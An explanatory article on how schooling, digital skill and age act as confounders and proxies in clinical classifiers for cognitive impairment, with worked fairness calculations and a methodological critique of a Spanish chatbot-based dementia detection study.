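# Education, digital skill and age as proxies in health classifiers

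## Health classifiers, proxies and confounding

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability of a health outcome from facts about a person. Diagnostic models estimate whether a condition is present, and prognostic models estimate whether it will appear later. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting on these models, describes their main use as supporting decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for further tests. A health classifier is a prediction model that gives a yes or no answer, usually by flagging everyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

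Developers build a classifier from the records of past patients. Each record contains input variables, called features, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model should learn to predict, such as a diagnosis of dementia. The training procedure adjusts the model to fit its outputs to the labels, and the developers then test it on records they had set aside. Neither step depends on why a feature is associated with the label. If dementia diagnoses are more common among people who left school early, a model with access to years of schooling will use that association. The same is true of age and digital skill, meaning a person's ability and experience with devices such as computers and smartphones.

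Screening for cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking beyond normal ageing, illustrates the consequences well. A screening test is short and does not settle the diagnosis. According to *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests*, it is meant to identify people with a high probability of impairment so that a neurologist or neuropsychologist can examine them properly. Two widely used tests, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), are scored out of 30, and a score below a chosen cutoff suggests impairment. Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?* that researchers judge the tests by how well they predict clinical diagnoses. This treats the diagnosis as the truth, although it is also a clinician's judgment.

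### Four routes from education to the label

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it affects. The graph needed here contains education, the true illness, the test result and the recorded label. Education has an arrow to each of the other three. The illness has arrows to the test result and the label, because ill people score lower and some of them are diagnosed. The test result also has an arrow to the label, because doctors look at scores when they diagnose. Age can take the place of education in this graph. *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores* (González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni, 2026) uses the same graph without the label, and with demographic characteristics in general in place of education.

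The simplest way education can affect the label is by affecting the risk of illness. Piccininni and colleagues treat older age and less education as causes of cognitive impairment. If they are right, a model that uses education is using real information about who is ill.

Education also affects test performance in healthy people. A healthy person with a narrow vocabulary and little arithmetic will probably lose points on the MMSE. Schooling therefore helps a model interpret a score, since 23 points from a retired professor are more worrying than 23 points from someone who had four years of school. At any given score, the effect of schooling on performance makes illness less likely in a person with little schooling, while its effect on risk makes illness more likely. The model learns only the net effect.

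Leist, Teyssier and Mur (2026) report in *Methodological innovations in studying marginalized populations in research on neurodegeneration and ageing* that people who use health care more are more likely to receive a dementia diagnosis. Undetected cases may be more common in groups that see doctors less. Education therefore affects the diagnosis label directly, apart from any effect on the disease, so a model trained on these labels is partly predicting who will be seen by a doctor.

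The remaining route is an accident of study design, which no arrow in the graph represents. Researchers sometimes draw ill participants from one population and healthy ones from another. *Tiled sparse coding in eigenspaces for the COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) drew on a collection of 5,856 chest X-rays, healthy or with ordinary pneumonia, from children aged one to five in Guangzhou. The 576 images in its COVID-19 collection came from adults. A classifier can do well on that data by telling small chests from large ones. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), a review of 61 studies that used chest images to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, found no model of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both. A dementia study that took its patients from a public clinic and its healthy volunteers from a university mailing list would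 have the same fault, with schooling instead of age.

Education is a confounder in this graph because it affects both the test result and the illness, which distorts the apparent link between them. Piccininni and colleagues draw age and education separately and count three paths between impairment and test score. Only the direct path, from impairment to score, is causal. The other two run back through age or education. Education can also be a proxy, a variable that predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else that nobody measured. Years of schooling may stand in for vocabulary, income or how easily a person gets a doctor's appointment. They are an imperfect proxy because, as González-Pérez and colleagues point out, people with the same number of years at school can differ in the knowledge a test requires.

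A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the illness, and that may fail on other data. An example comes from the Pitt corpus, a public collection of recordings in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a picture. Many research groups have trained speech classifiers on it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a model on only the silent parts of the recordings and reached 98.9% accuracy. After they removed steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silence fell to 63.1%. On silence from a Mandarin dataset, it was 57.3%, close to chance. They attribute the result to differences in background noise and other recording conditions between patients and controls.

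Cleaning the data to remedy this has had mixed results. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, trained models on noisy original recordings and on several cleaned versions, then tested them on an independently collected set. The models trained on the noisy originals did best. This suggests that noise removal can discard useful signal or add artefacts, but the ranking could easily change because the test set has only 56 recordings.

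Another remedy is to match the ill and healthy groups. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020) introduced a shared dataset balanced for age and gender, and *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023) also addressed imbalances in education. Matching removes the confounding that recruitment introduces, but only for the matched variables. It also makes the sample less representative of the people who come for screening, among whom the ill are older on average. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about balanced benchmarks, since low literacy, depression and hearing loss are common in real screening populations.

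### Counting errors in two education groups

The table gives invented counts for a screening tool in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with less schooling, 30% are ill, compared with 20% in the other group.

| Group and result | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less schooling, flagged | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Less schooling, not flagged | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| More schooling, flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
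| More schooling, not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags. It is 80% (240 out of 300) in the group with less schooling and 60% (120 out of 200) in the group with more. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the tool flags. It is about 23% (160 out of 700) in the group with less schooling and 10% (80 out of 800) in the group with more. The tool therefore misses ill people with more schooling twice as often as those with less (40% against 20%), and it wrongly flags healthy people with less schooling more than twice as often as those with more. Pooling the groups gives a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 16%, which don't match the rates in either group.

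The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random ill person as more at risk than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, the AUC here is 0.79 for people with less schooling and 0.75 for people with more. These values are close, so comparing them misses most of the gap in errors between the two groups.

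A tool is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Suppose the tool reports a risk of 60% for everyone it flags and 10% for everyone else. In both groups, 60% of the flagged people are ill (240 of 400 and 120 of 200), as are 10% of the rest. The tool is therefore perfectly calibrated for each group.

The tool in the table still fails equalized odds, the best-known test of equal treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines this criterion as requiring the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate in every group. Group membership may then influence the prediction only through the true outcome, which rules out using the group as a proxy for the illness. The tool also fails equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only equal sensitivity. All of these measures depend on the "ill" column being correct. In practice that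 column holds labels, and if doctors miss more cases in one group, the measured rates will be wrong for that group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this conflict arises with any imperfect score when groups have different rates of illness. If a score is calibrated, each group's average score must equal its rate of illness, so a group with ten percentage points more illness needs an average ten points higher. If ill people had the same average score in both groups, and healthy people did too, the extra illness would raise the group's average by less than ten points, unless every ill person scored 100% and every healthy person 0%.

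The exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal frequency of illness, and a near miss on all the criteria requires something close to one of them. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on the problem. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. For these, miscalibration between the groups and the gap in average scores among people with the same true outcome, each with suitable weights, add up to a fixed total:

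total = mean squared error × (group's share of the ill − group's share of the healthy)

In the table the mean squared error is 0.135. People with less schooling make up 60% of the ill and about 47% of the healthy, so the total unfairness is 0.018. Calibration is perfect, so all of it consists of unequal scores. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness between unequal scores and miscalibration, whereas a more accurate model reduces the total. The terms can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total even though both still affect people.

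In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) argue that which fairness criterion to relax depends on the intended clinical use and the kind of disparity. If a flag leads only to a harmless second test, unequal sensitivity is probably the bigger worry; if it leads to stigma or a lost driving licence, false positives matter more. Developers seldom reach this choice. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 45 high-impact papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness measure.

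### Moving a classifier to new people

A variable can predict an illness well without causing it. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the example of yellow fingers and lung cancer. Smoking causes both, so yellow fingers predict the disease, but cleaning them does not lower the risk. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise against excluding a predictor merely because it is not a cause, but warn that it may generalise less well to other settings. For example, a model that relies on yellow fingers would probably predict lung cancer less well in a town where dye often stains people's fingers.

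Even a sound link between a predictor and an illness can behave differently in a new population, and van Amsterdam shows that the difference depends on whether the model predicts from causes or effects of the illness. If a model predicts from effects, such as symptoms or test scores, and the illness becomes rarer but affects people in the same way, then sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUC all hold, but calibration does not. Suppose only 10% of the group with less schooling were ill, instead of the 30% in the table. The tool would still flag 80% of the ill and 23% of the healthy, but the risk of illness among those flagged would fall from 60% to 28%. If a model predicts from causes, its calibration holds when the mix of people changes, but its AUC changes. A classifier that combines an MMSE score with years of education uses both kinds of predictor, so neither guarantee applies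 to it.

The evidence for this in cognitive impairment comes from simulation. Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, estimated a causal graph from 1,737 participants in an Alzheimer's study, used it to generate artificial populations, and changed their age, genes or protein levels. Models that used causes of impairment, including education, kept their calibration better than models that used its consequences, such as the MMSE score. There was no consistent trend in AUC. The estimated graph had some odd features, including a small effect of greater age lowering the chance of impairment, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

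Shortcuts can fail worse than this, because the link between the shortcut and the illness can vanish or reverse. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) studied classifiers that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, and the classifiers learn to rely on the tube. One classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where only the ill had drains, but 0.23, far worse than chance, where only the healthy had them. Kina and Petersen attribute the failure to ordinary training, which calibrates each group, with and without a drain, to its own frequency of illness in the training data. When they recalibrated both groups to the same frequency, the AUC was 0.73 on both sets of images.

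The same adjustment is possible for education groups, but whether it helps depends on why the frequency of dementia differs between them in the training data. If the difference comes only from how the researchers recruited participants, giving the groups a common frequency removes an error. If less schooling really does raise the risk of dementia, the adjustment discards information about who is ill.

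## A chatbot study in which digital skill outranked education

*Automatic detection of cognitive impairment in elderly people using an entertainment chatbot* (2022), by de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues at the University of Vigo in Spain, describes an early classifier that considers education, digital skill and age. The chatbot reads the news aloud to older people and asks them about it, and the classifier then estimates whether they have cognitive impairment. The developers wanted to spare staff the work of formal testing and to avoid the white-coat effect, in which people perform worse because they know someone is examining them. Only 30 people took part, but the published details are enough to check the main result and to show how an automatic ranking can put one personal variable above another.

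### How the study worked

The participants, who were 76 years old on average, all attended occupational therapy workshops at AFAGA, an association in Galicia for the relatives of people with dementia. The labels are ratings by AFAGA's gerontologists, who classed each person's impairment as absent, mild or severe on the Global Deterioration Scale, a standard scale for the stages of dementia. Eighteen people had some impairment and 12 had none. (The paper also gives the impaired share as 57%, which would be 17 people, but its other percentages fit 18.) Since everyone came from the same workshops, the study avoids drawing ill and healthy people from different populations. However, unimpaired people who attend therapy at a dementia association are probably not typical of those who come for screening.

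The experiment lasted three months and had five sessions, each with one news item. The chatbot, which appeared as an animated dog, read out the opening paragraph of a story from Spain's public broadcaster and then asked four questions. The first three kept the conversation going, for example by asking whether the listener had heard of someone in the news. The last tested attention and short-term memory. After a story about electricity subsidies, for instance, the chatbot might ask what was going to happen on 15 September.

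The program scores the reply to the last question by comparing it with a reference answer from the story. For each word in the reference answer, it uses a database of word meanings to find the closest word of the same type in the reply. Nouns and verbs make up 80% of the score, and adjectives and adverbs the other 20%. If the right answer is that a teacher took blank paper to his home in the mountain, a reply about a man taking sheets of paper to his house on a hill gets 0.8, and one about a man breaking a chair in a shop gets 0.25.

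These similarity scores averaged 0.42 for unimpaired people, 0.29 for those with mild impairment and 0.08 for those with severe impairment. Average answer length also fell across the three groups, from 54 characters to 38 and then 31. The third session was hard for everyone because the story contained technical terms such as *pymes*, the Spanish abbreviation for small and medium-sized enterprises. Unimpaired people averaged 0.12 in that session and mildly impaired people 0.11, so the score probably depended more on vocabulary than on impairment.

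Caregivers filled in a sheet recording each participant's age, schooling and technology skill, and whether the person was focused and whether they were stressed. Seventeen people had basic technology skill, meaning, for example, that they regularly used a computer or smartphone. Schooling had only two levels, a university degree (14 people) or no degree (16 people), so the lower level grouped someone who left school at ten with someone who finished secondary school.

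### From eleven features to six

The developers considered eleven features and kept six. The table lists them all, with the six in order of importance.

| Feature | Source | Rank |
|---|---|---:|
| Average answer length in characters | Conversation | 1 |
| Focus | Caregivers' sheet | 2 |
| Similarity score, session 2 | Conversation | 3 |
| Age, in ten-year bands | Caregivers' sheet | 4 |
| Technology skill | Caregivers' sheet | 5 |
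| Similarity score, session 4 | Conversation | 6 |
| Stress | Caregivers' sheet | Not kept |
| Education | Caregivers' sheet | Not kept |
| Similarity scores, sessions 1, 3 and 5 (three features) | Conversation | Not kept |

The abstract describes the classifier as using textual features, but three of the six features come from the caregivers' sheet. The most problematic is focus, the second most important feature, which is a caregiver's judgement of how well someone paid attention. The caregiver probably knew whether that person had a diagnosis, so the rating may reflect the caregiver's opinion about the label the classifier is supposed to predict. Someone also has to watch each conversation to provide this rating, although the assessment was meant to be automatic.

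Education was not on the list, although impaired people with more schooling had higher similarity scores. Among impaired people without technology skill, those with a degree averaged 0.34 and those without one 0.26. Among those with technology skill, the averages were 0.32 and 0.29. De Arriba-Pérez and colleagues note that the algorithm still ranked technology skill above education.

The two findings are compatible. The averages compare impaired people with each other, whereas the ranking depends on how well a feature separates impaired people from unimpaired ones. If a degree raised everybody's score but was equally common in both groups, it wouldn't help tell them apart. The averages are also uncertain, because they come from 18 people split into four groups. For impaired people with both a degree and technology skill, the standard deviation (0.35) is larger than the average.

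### Feature selection and gain ratio

Feature selection methods fall into three families. Filter methods score the features before training, using a statistic such as each feature's correlation with the label. Wrapper methods train the classifier on many subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best. Embedded methods select features during training. A decision tree, for example, classifies people through a series of tests on their features, and it may not use every feature.

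The choice of method can matter a great deal. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* gives the example of a dataset on two types of leukaemia, from which one team selected 50 genes with a filter and another selected 8 with a wrapper.

The Vigo study used a filter to select features and then trained four kinds of classifier, of which a decision tree did best. The tree may have used only some of the six features. The paper doesn't show the tree, so it is unclear whether technology skill affected any prediction.

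The filter came from Weka, a machine learning package, and ranks features by their gain ratio. Rodriguez, in *The gain ratio measure*, credits the idea to J. R. Quinlan's 1986 paper on decision trees. Pentaho's *GainRatioAttributeEval*, a page of documentation for the Weka tool, gives the formula:

gain ratio = (H(label) − H(label | feature)) / H(feature)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no variable where a share p of people are "yes", it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This equals 1 when the two answers are equally common and 0 when everyone has the same answer. H(label | feature) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after learning the feature. It is the average entropy of the label within the groups defined by the feature, weighted by group size.

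The numerator is the information gain, or how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Dividing by H(feature) penalises features with many values, which teaching notes from the University of Alberta describe as a way to compare features fairly. Without this correction, a patient's record number would look like a perfect predictor, because each number belongs to one person whose diagnosis is on file. Weka divides numeric features into bands before scoring them.

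### A worked example

The paper doesn't report the gain ratios, or how many people in each technology and education group were impaired. The counts in the next table are therefore invented, but they match the published totals. Of the 30 people, 18 were impaired, 17 had technology skill and 14 had a degree.

| Feature | Impaired, by group | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---:|
| Technology skill | 8 of 17 skilled, 10 of 13 unskilled | 0.069 |
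| Education, version A | 11 of 16 without a degree, 7 of 14 with one | 0.026 |
| Education, version B | 12 of 16 without a degree, 6 of 14 with one | 0.079 |

With 18 of 30 people impaired, the entropy of the label is 0.971. Among the 17 skilled people, 8 are impaired, which gives an entropy of 0.998. Among the other 13, 10 are impaired, which gives 0.779. The weighted average is 0.903, so knowing a person's technology skill reduces the uncertainty by 0.068. Dividing this reduction by the entropy of technology skill, 0.987, gives a gain ratio of 0.069.

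In version A, education scores well below technology skill. Version B differs only in that an impaired person with a degree and an unimpaired person without one have swapped schooling, which is enough to put education first.

The link between technology skill and impairment was probably stronger in the real sample than in this example. The paper reports that 91.67% of unimpaired people and 61.11% of impaired people were relaxed, or 11 of 12 and 11 of 18. These counts give stress a gain ratio of 0.111. Stress did not make the final six, so technology skill presumably scored higher. If skilled people were less often impaired, then at most 7 of the 17 skilled people were impaired, and 7 would give a gain ratio of 0.151. Whether technology skill ranks above education could still depend on swapping one impaired and one unimpaired person between the education groups. Education would score 0.079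 if 12 of the 16 people without a degree were impaired, and 0.161 if 13 were.

This instability is common in small samples. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) warns that adding or removing a few cases can strongly affect which features an algorithm selects, and that irrelevant variables can look relevant by chance. In the invented example, if technology skill were unrelated to impairment, a gain ratio of 0.069 or more would still occur in about 14% of samples with the same totals.

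Gain ratio also rates each feature separately, which is a weakness at any sample size, because education can help a classifier interpret a test score even when it is useless alone. Suppose that half the people at each level of education are impaired, so education has a gain ratio of zero. Suppose also that unimpaired graduates score 0.6 and impaired graduates 0.4, while unimpaired people without a degree score 0.4 and impaired ones 0.2. A score of 0.4 could then come from an impaired graduate or an unimpaired person without a degree, and knowing the person's education identifies which. A gain-ratio filter could discard education here, but a wrapper that tried education and the score together would find that they predict impairment perfectly.

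### Checking the 86.67% accuracy

The decision tree classified 26 of the 30 participants correctly, an accuracy of 86.67%. De Arriba-Pérez and colleagues report the share of each group that each classifier got right, and these shares convert exactly into numbers of people.

| Classifier | Impaired, correct (of 18) | Unimpaired, correct (of 12) | All correct (of 30) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | 15 | 11 | 26 (87%) |
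| Support vector machine | 13 | 10 | 23 (77%) |
| Random forest | 13 | 8 | 21 (70%) |
| Bayesian network | 10 | 9 | 19 (63%) |
| Calling everyone impaired | 18 | 0 | 18 (60%) |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows that a rule that ignores all the features would have been right 60% of the time. The tree classified eight more people correctly than that rule would have. It cleared 11 unimpaired people whom the rule would have flagged, but missed 3 impaired people whom the rule would have caught.

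The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 26 out of 30 is about 70% to 95%, so the tree probably does better than the rule if the test was fair. The error rates that matter in screening are much less certain. Sensitivity was 83% (95% interval 61% to 94%), and the false-positive rate was 8% (1% to 35%).

The high share of impaired people in the sample also makes the tool look better than it is. The tree flagged 16 people, 15 of whom were impaired. If only 10% of people were impaired and the error rates stayed the same, about 53% of those flagged would be impaired.

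The headline figure is also the best of four results. When researchers try several classifiers on the same people and report only the best, part of its lead is usually luck. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* measured this effect by running ten common methods on gene data and described it as drastic. In the Vigo study, the single tree classified five more people correctly than the random forest. A random forest combines the votes of many trees and usually does at least as well as one tree, so chance may well explain some of that gap.

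### Selecting features before testing

The developers tested the classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. They sensibly kept each person's entries together, so that nobody was in both the training data and the test data. However, they describe ranking the features on the sample before cross-validating.

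If the ranking used all 30 people, data from the three or so people in each test part had already influenced the choice of features. In the worked example, the schooling of two people decides whether education ranks above technology skill. If those two were in the test part, the classifier would be using a feature that ranked highly partly because it fit their data. Its accuracy on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new people.

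Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, studied the problem with random numbers. Their artificial data had two classes of equal size with no real difference between them, so an unbiased test should give an accuracy of about 50%. When they developed the model on all the data and then cross-validated it, the accuracy was too high. The bias was strong in small samples and still visible with 1,000 cases. Selecting features on the pooled data contributed considerably more to the bias than tuning the classifier's settings did.

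The bias disappeared with nested cross-validation, in which the developer repeats every step, including feature selection, using only the training parts. Vabalas and colleagues also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Reported accuracy was higher in smaller studies, and sample size accounted for 49% of its variation. The median study had 80 participants, nearly three times as many as the Vigo study.

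Research on genes and proteins gives more extreme examples, because with so many candidate features, some will fit the labels by chance. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* cites an experiment in which selecting features on all the data led to perfect classification of completely fake datasets. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (2008) used real breast cancer data to compare selecting eight genes once on all the data with selecting them again in each round of cross-validation. The estimated error was higher when selection was repeated, and the rounds did not always produce the same eight genes.

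The Vigo study had only eleven candidate variables, so its bias is probably much smaller. *Robust Data Integration Method for Classification of Biomedical Data* similarly argues that selecting its clinical variables once on the whole dataset should have caused little bias, because there were few of them and the border between relevant and irrelevant ones was sharp. The border may not have been as sharp in the Vigo study, where stress missed the final six with a gain ratio of 0.111. Only a new analysis of the data could show how many of the 26 correct classifications depend on the order of the steps.

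The simple remedy is to split the data before doing anything that could influence the result, as *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) advises. In *Applying machine learning to high-dimensional proteomics datasets*, a search for proteins that indicate Alzheimer's disease, the researchers selected features separately in each of five rounds and proposed only the proteins that appeared in all five. The same approach in Vigo would have produced ten rankings and shown how often technology skill ranked above education.

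Even a stable ranking would not show how much the personal variables contribute to accuracy. To measure that, the developers would have to train the classifier on answer length and the two similarity scores alone, then add focus, age and technology skill one at a time, but they report no model without the personal variables. The study shows that technology skill ranked above education in one sample of 30 people, but not that it improved the predictions. It also does not show why technology skill was related to impairment, since people may give up their devices because their memory is failing.

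### What the group's later systems use

The Vigo group's next classifiers dropped age, schooling and technology skill as features. De Arriba-Pérez and García-Méndez (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models through Natural Language Processing*, used ChatGPT both to hold the conversation and to rate it afterwards. Their 22 basic features include memory loss, fluency, initiative, sadness and the use of long, uncommon words. A person's choice of words may still reflect their age, schooling and technology skill.

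They also ran this system on the data from the 2022 study, where its accuracy was 77.70%. This is the closest thing available to a test without the personal variables, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the features, algorithm and testing method also changed. The published rates fit 115 correct out of 148 conversations, so the unit is now the conversation rather than the person. The system also learned continuously from the conversations it had already classified, so it could have learned from someone's first session before classifying their second.

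De Arriba-Pérez and García-Méndez present the result as an improvement on the 2022 random forest, by 10 percentage points for impaired people and 4 for unimpaired people. The new system was about 1 point worse for impaired people and 21 points worse for unimpaired people than the decision tree, the classifier the group chose in 2022. Some of that loss may come from leaving out focus, age and technology skill, but these results cannot show how much.

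The same group's *Explainable cognitive decline detection in free dialogues with a Machine Learning approach* (de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024) reports a far higher accuracy, 98.47%. The system had 42 users, 14 of them impaired, who took part in 523 sessions. ChatGPT again rated the conversations, and the features again did not include age, schooling or technology skill. However, the cross-validation split the data by session, and the paper mentions no step to keep each user's sessions together.

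This matters because most of the selected features summarise a user's past sessions as well as the current one, so two sessions with the same person will look alike. With about 12 sessions per user, a random split would put most of a person's sessions in the training data and one or two in the test set. The classifier could then do well by matching test sessions to people whose diagnoses were in the training data. A test on new users would show how much of the 98.47% remains when such matching is impossible.

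The instructions to ChatGPT were another possible source of leakage, since they included a space for the user's impairments and medication. A dementia drug listed there would give away the diagnosis. There is some evidence that this did not happen. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same kind of information and asked it directly whether the user was impaired, it was right in 299 of 523 sessions (57.17%), one more than if it had answered "no" every time.

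The group has continued to develop these tools, and the later conversations took place through Celia, an assistant for older people. The University of Vigo's *Celia and Digital4Rural* (2025) puts Celia's potential audience at the more than 700,000 people in Galicia aged 65 or over, more than 100,000 of whom live alone. In *Caso de uso Celiaspace* (June 2025), González Castaño listed algorithms for cognitive state, anxiety and depression as work in progress, due by the end of that year. *Detecting anxiety and depression in dialogues* (2024) also uses features from conversation, such as loneliness and repeated ideas.

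Other researchers claim less for such conversations. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) examines whether chatbot interviews contain signs of perceived decline and does not present the chatbot as a clinical detector of impairment.

The Vigo group may use social variables again, but to check its classifier for errors rather than as inputs to its predictions. De Arriba-Pérez and García-Méndez plan to collect data on gender, race and socioeconomic status to measure whether the system works less well for some groups.

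## Education and age as causes of illness and of low test scores

Older people and people with little schooling can score low on a test because they are ill, or because age and schooling affect test performance even without illness. A classifier learns only the combined effect, so separating the two requires other evidence.

### Dementia by age and schooling

Age is the clearer risk factor. In *Prevalence of Alzheimer’s disease pathology in the community*, Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025) measured p-tau217 in 11,486 blood samples from a Norwegian health study. P-tau217 is a form of the protein tau that rises in the blood as the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease build up in the brain. Fewer than 8% of people aged 58 to 69 had a level that indicates the disease, compared with 65% of those over 90. The share who had both dementia and a high level was 2% among people aged 70 to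 74 and 25% among those aged 85 to 89.

Livingston, Huntley and colleagues (2024) list less education among 14 modifiable risk factors in *Dementia prevention, intervention, and care*, the latest report of the Lancet Commission on dementia. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies from Latin America in which 21.4% of people with no schooling had dementia, compared with 9.9% of those with at least a year. Some of this gap may be due to age, since older generations usually had less schooling.

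Researchers often express the size of a risk as a population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if nobody had the risk factor. It assumes that the factor causes the illness. If a share p of people have the factor, and it multiplies their risk by RR, then:

fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If little schooling multiplies the risk of dementia by 1.5, the fraction of cases attributable to it is about 5% where one person in ten has little schooling and 17% where four in ten do. The Commission's worldwide estimate for less education is 5%, according to Cambridge Public Health, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. *The potential for dementia prevention in Brazil* applies the Commission's relative risks to a national survey and estimates 9.5% for Brazil, the largest of the 14 factors.

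*The landscape of dementia in India* reports 22% for India, but part of the difference may come from how "low education" is defined. In rich countries it usually means not finishing secondary school, while some Indian researchers use it to mean no formal schooling. A classifier with a yes-or-no feature for low education could therefore learn different things in the two settings.

### Cognitive reserve

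Brain disease does not always lead to dementia. In an American sample that Livingston and colleagues cite, 10% of unimpaired 70-year-olds and 33% of unimpaired 85-year-olds had signs of amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in the brain. Most people in this position will never develop dementia. Many researchers think that education builds cognitive reserve, the ability to withstand this kind of damage without symptoms.

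An educated person may be able to pass a test while ill. Maduro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) warn in *Accuracy of the Mini-Mental State Examination and Montreal Cognitive Assessment* that cognitive reserve may hide early decline in highly educated people.

Reserve, in the strict sense, means that the same brain damage reduces ability less in people with more education. *Reevaluating the role of education on cognitive decline and brain aging* (2025), the largest test of this idea, analyzed 407,356 memory scores from 170,795 people over 50 in 33 countries, and brain scans from 6,472 people. Those with more education had better memories, but education did not protect them from decline. Brain regions linked to memory shrank by 0.68 standard deviations per decade in the group with more education and 0.74 in the group with less. The same amount of shrinkage also came with a similar loss of memory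 in both groups, whereas reserve predicts a smaller loss in the group with more education.

Berggren, Nilsson and Lövdén (2018) reached the same conclusion about decline in *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging*, using data from Betula, a long-running study in northern Sweden. They argue that education is related to performance in old age only because the two become linked early in life.

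A higher starting point can still let an educated person pass a test while ill. Suppose two people each lose one MMSE point a year, one starting from 29 and the other from 26, and a score below 24 suggests impairment. The person who started at 26 falls below the cutoff after three years, and the other after six. Leist and colleagues similarly describe severe impairment as falling below the level of functioning needed to live independently.

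In this example, the higher starting point that comes with education may really delay dementia if dementia means losing the ability to live independently. But if it means having a brain disease, the two people are equally ill, and the test detects the disease three years later in the more educated one.

Some tests may be less sensitive to cognitive reserve than others. Parra, Thumala and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive reserve and memory markers in the dementia continuum*, studied 414 people, most of whom had memory complaints or measurable decline. Reserve helped predict how much people recalled on a standard memory test, but not how well they held combinations of visual features in mind. However, the visual test may be of little use for detecting illness, because whether someone was healthy or declining explained only 1.8% of the variation in its scores.

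### Other explanations for the link with schooling

Schooling may be a proxy for something else that affects dementia, such as the quality of the school. Livingston and colleagues cite an estimate that differences in school quality, measured by reading levels at age 14 or 15, account for about half of the disparities in dementia between racial groups in the United States. They also conclude that the level of education a person reaches matters more than the number of years. Years of schooling, the usual feature in a classifier, is therefore a crude measure even if education protects against dementia.

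Work is another possible explanation, because people with more education tend to have more stimulating jobs. In a study of 107,896 people that the Commission cites, the dementia rate was 20% lower among people with stimulating work but little education than among people with neither, and 37% lower among people with both. Among people with stimulating jobs, then, those with more education had a rate about 21% lower (0.63 / 0.80 = 0.79), which suggests that education still makes a difference.

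People with little schooling also tend to be poorer, and poverty affects health. *Socioeconomic deprivation and dementia risk in New Zealand* estimates that 13 modifiable risks, including smoking, hearing loss and less education, account for 36.0% of dementia in the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and 45.8% in the most deprived. Some of the harm may begin in childhood. Leist and colleagues describe evidence that people from disadvantaged communities have smaller brains in old age, and that early adversity is associated with later dementia.

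Brain differences may even affect how much schooling people get. In the 33-country analysis, education was more closely related to the size of the skull cavity than to the volume of the brain regions that support memory. The skull cavity grows mostly in early childhood, so later schooling can hardly have enlarged it. Children with larger brains and greater ability were probably more likely to stay in education.

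*Risk and protective factors of healthy cognitive ageing across diverse global cohorts* (2025) found that schooling had an effect on cognition six decades later. It used a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than personal choice affect who gets more schooling. The outcome was cognition, not dementia, so schooling could raise people's scores for life without changing their chance of getting a brain disease.

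### Biased items and equal ability

Test scores also vary with age and education in people who have no impairment. Maduro and colleagues cite a study of healthy people in which age and education together accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in MMSE scores. *Age-related cognitive decline and associations with sex, education and apolipoprotein E genotype* combines 14 studies with 42,170 participants, of whom only 3.3% had dementia at the start. Performance fell with age on every measure. Processing speed fell fastest, by 0.26 standard deviations per decade.

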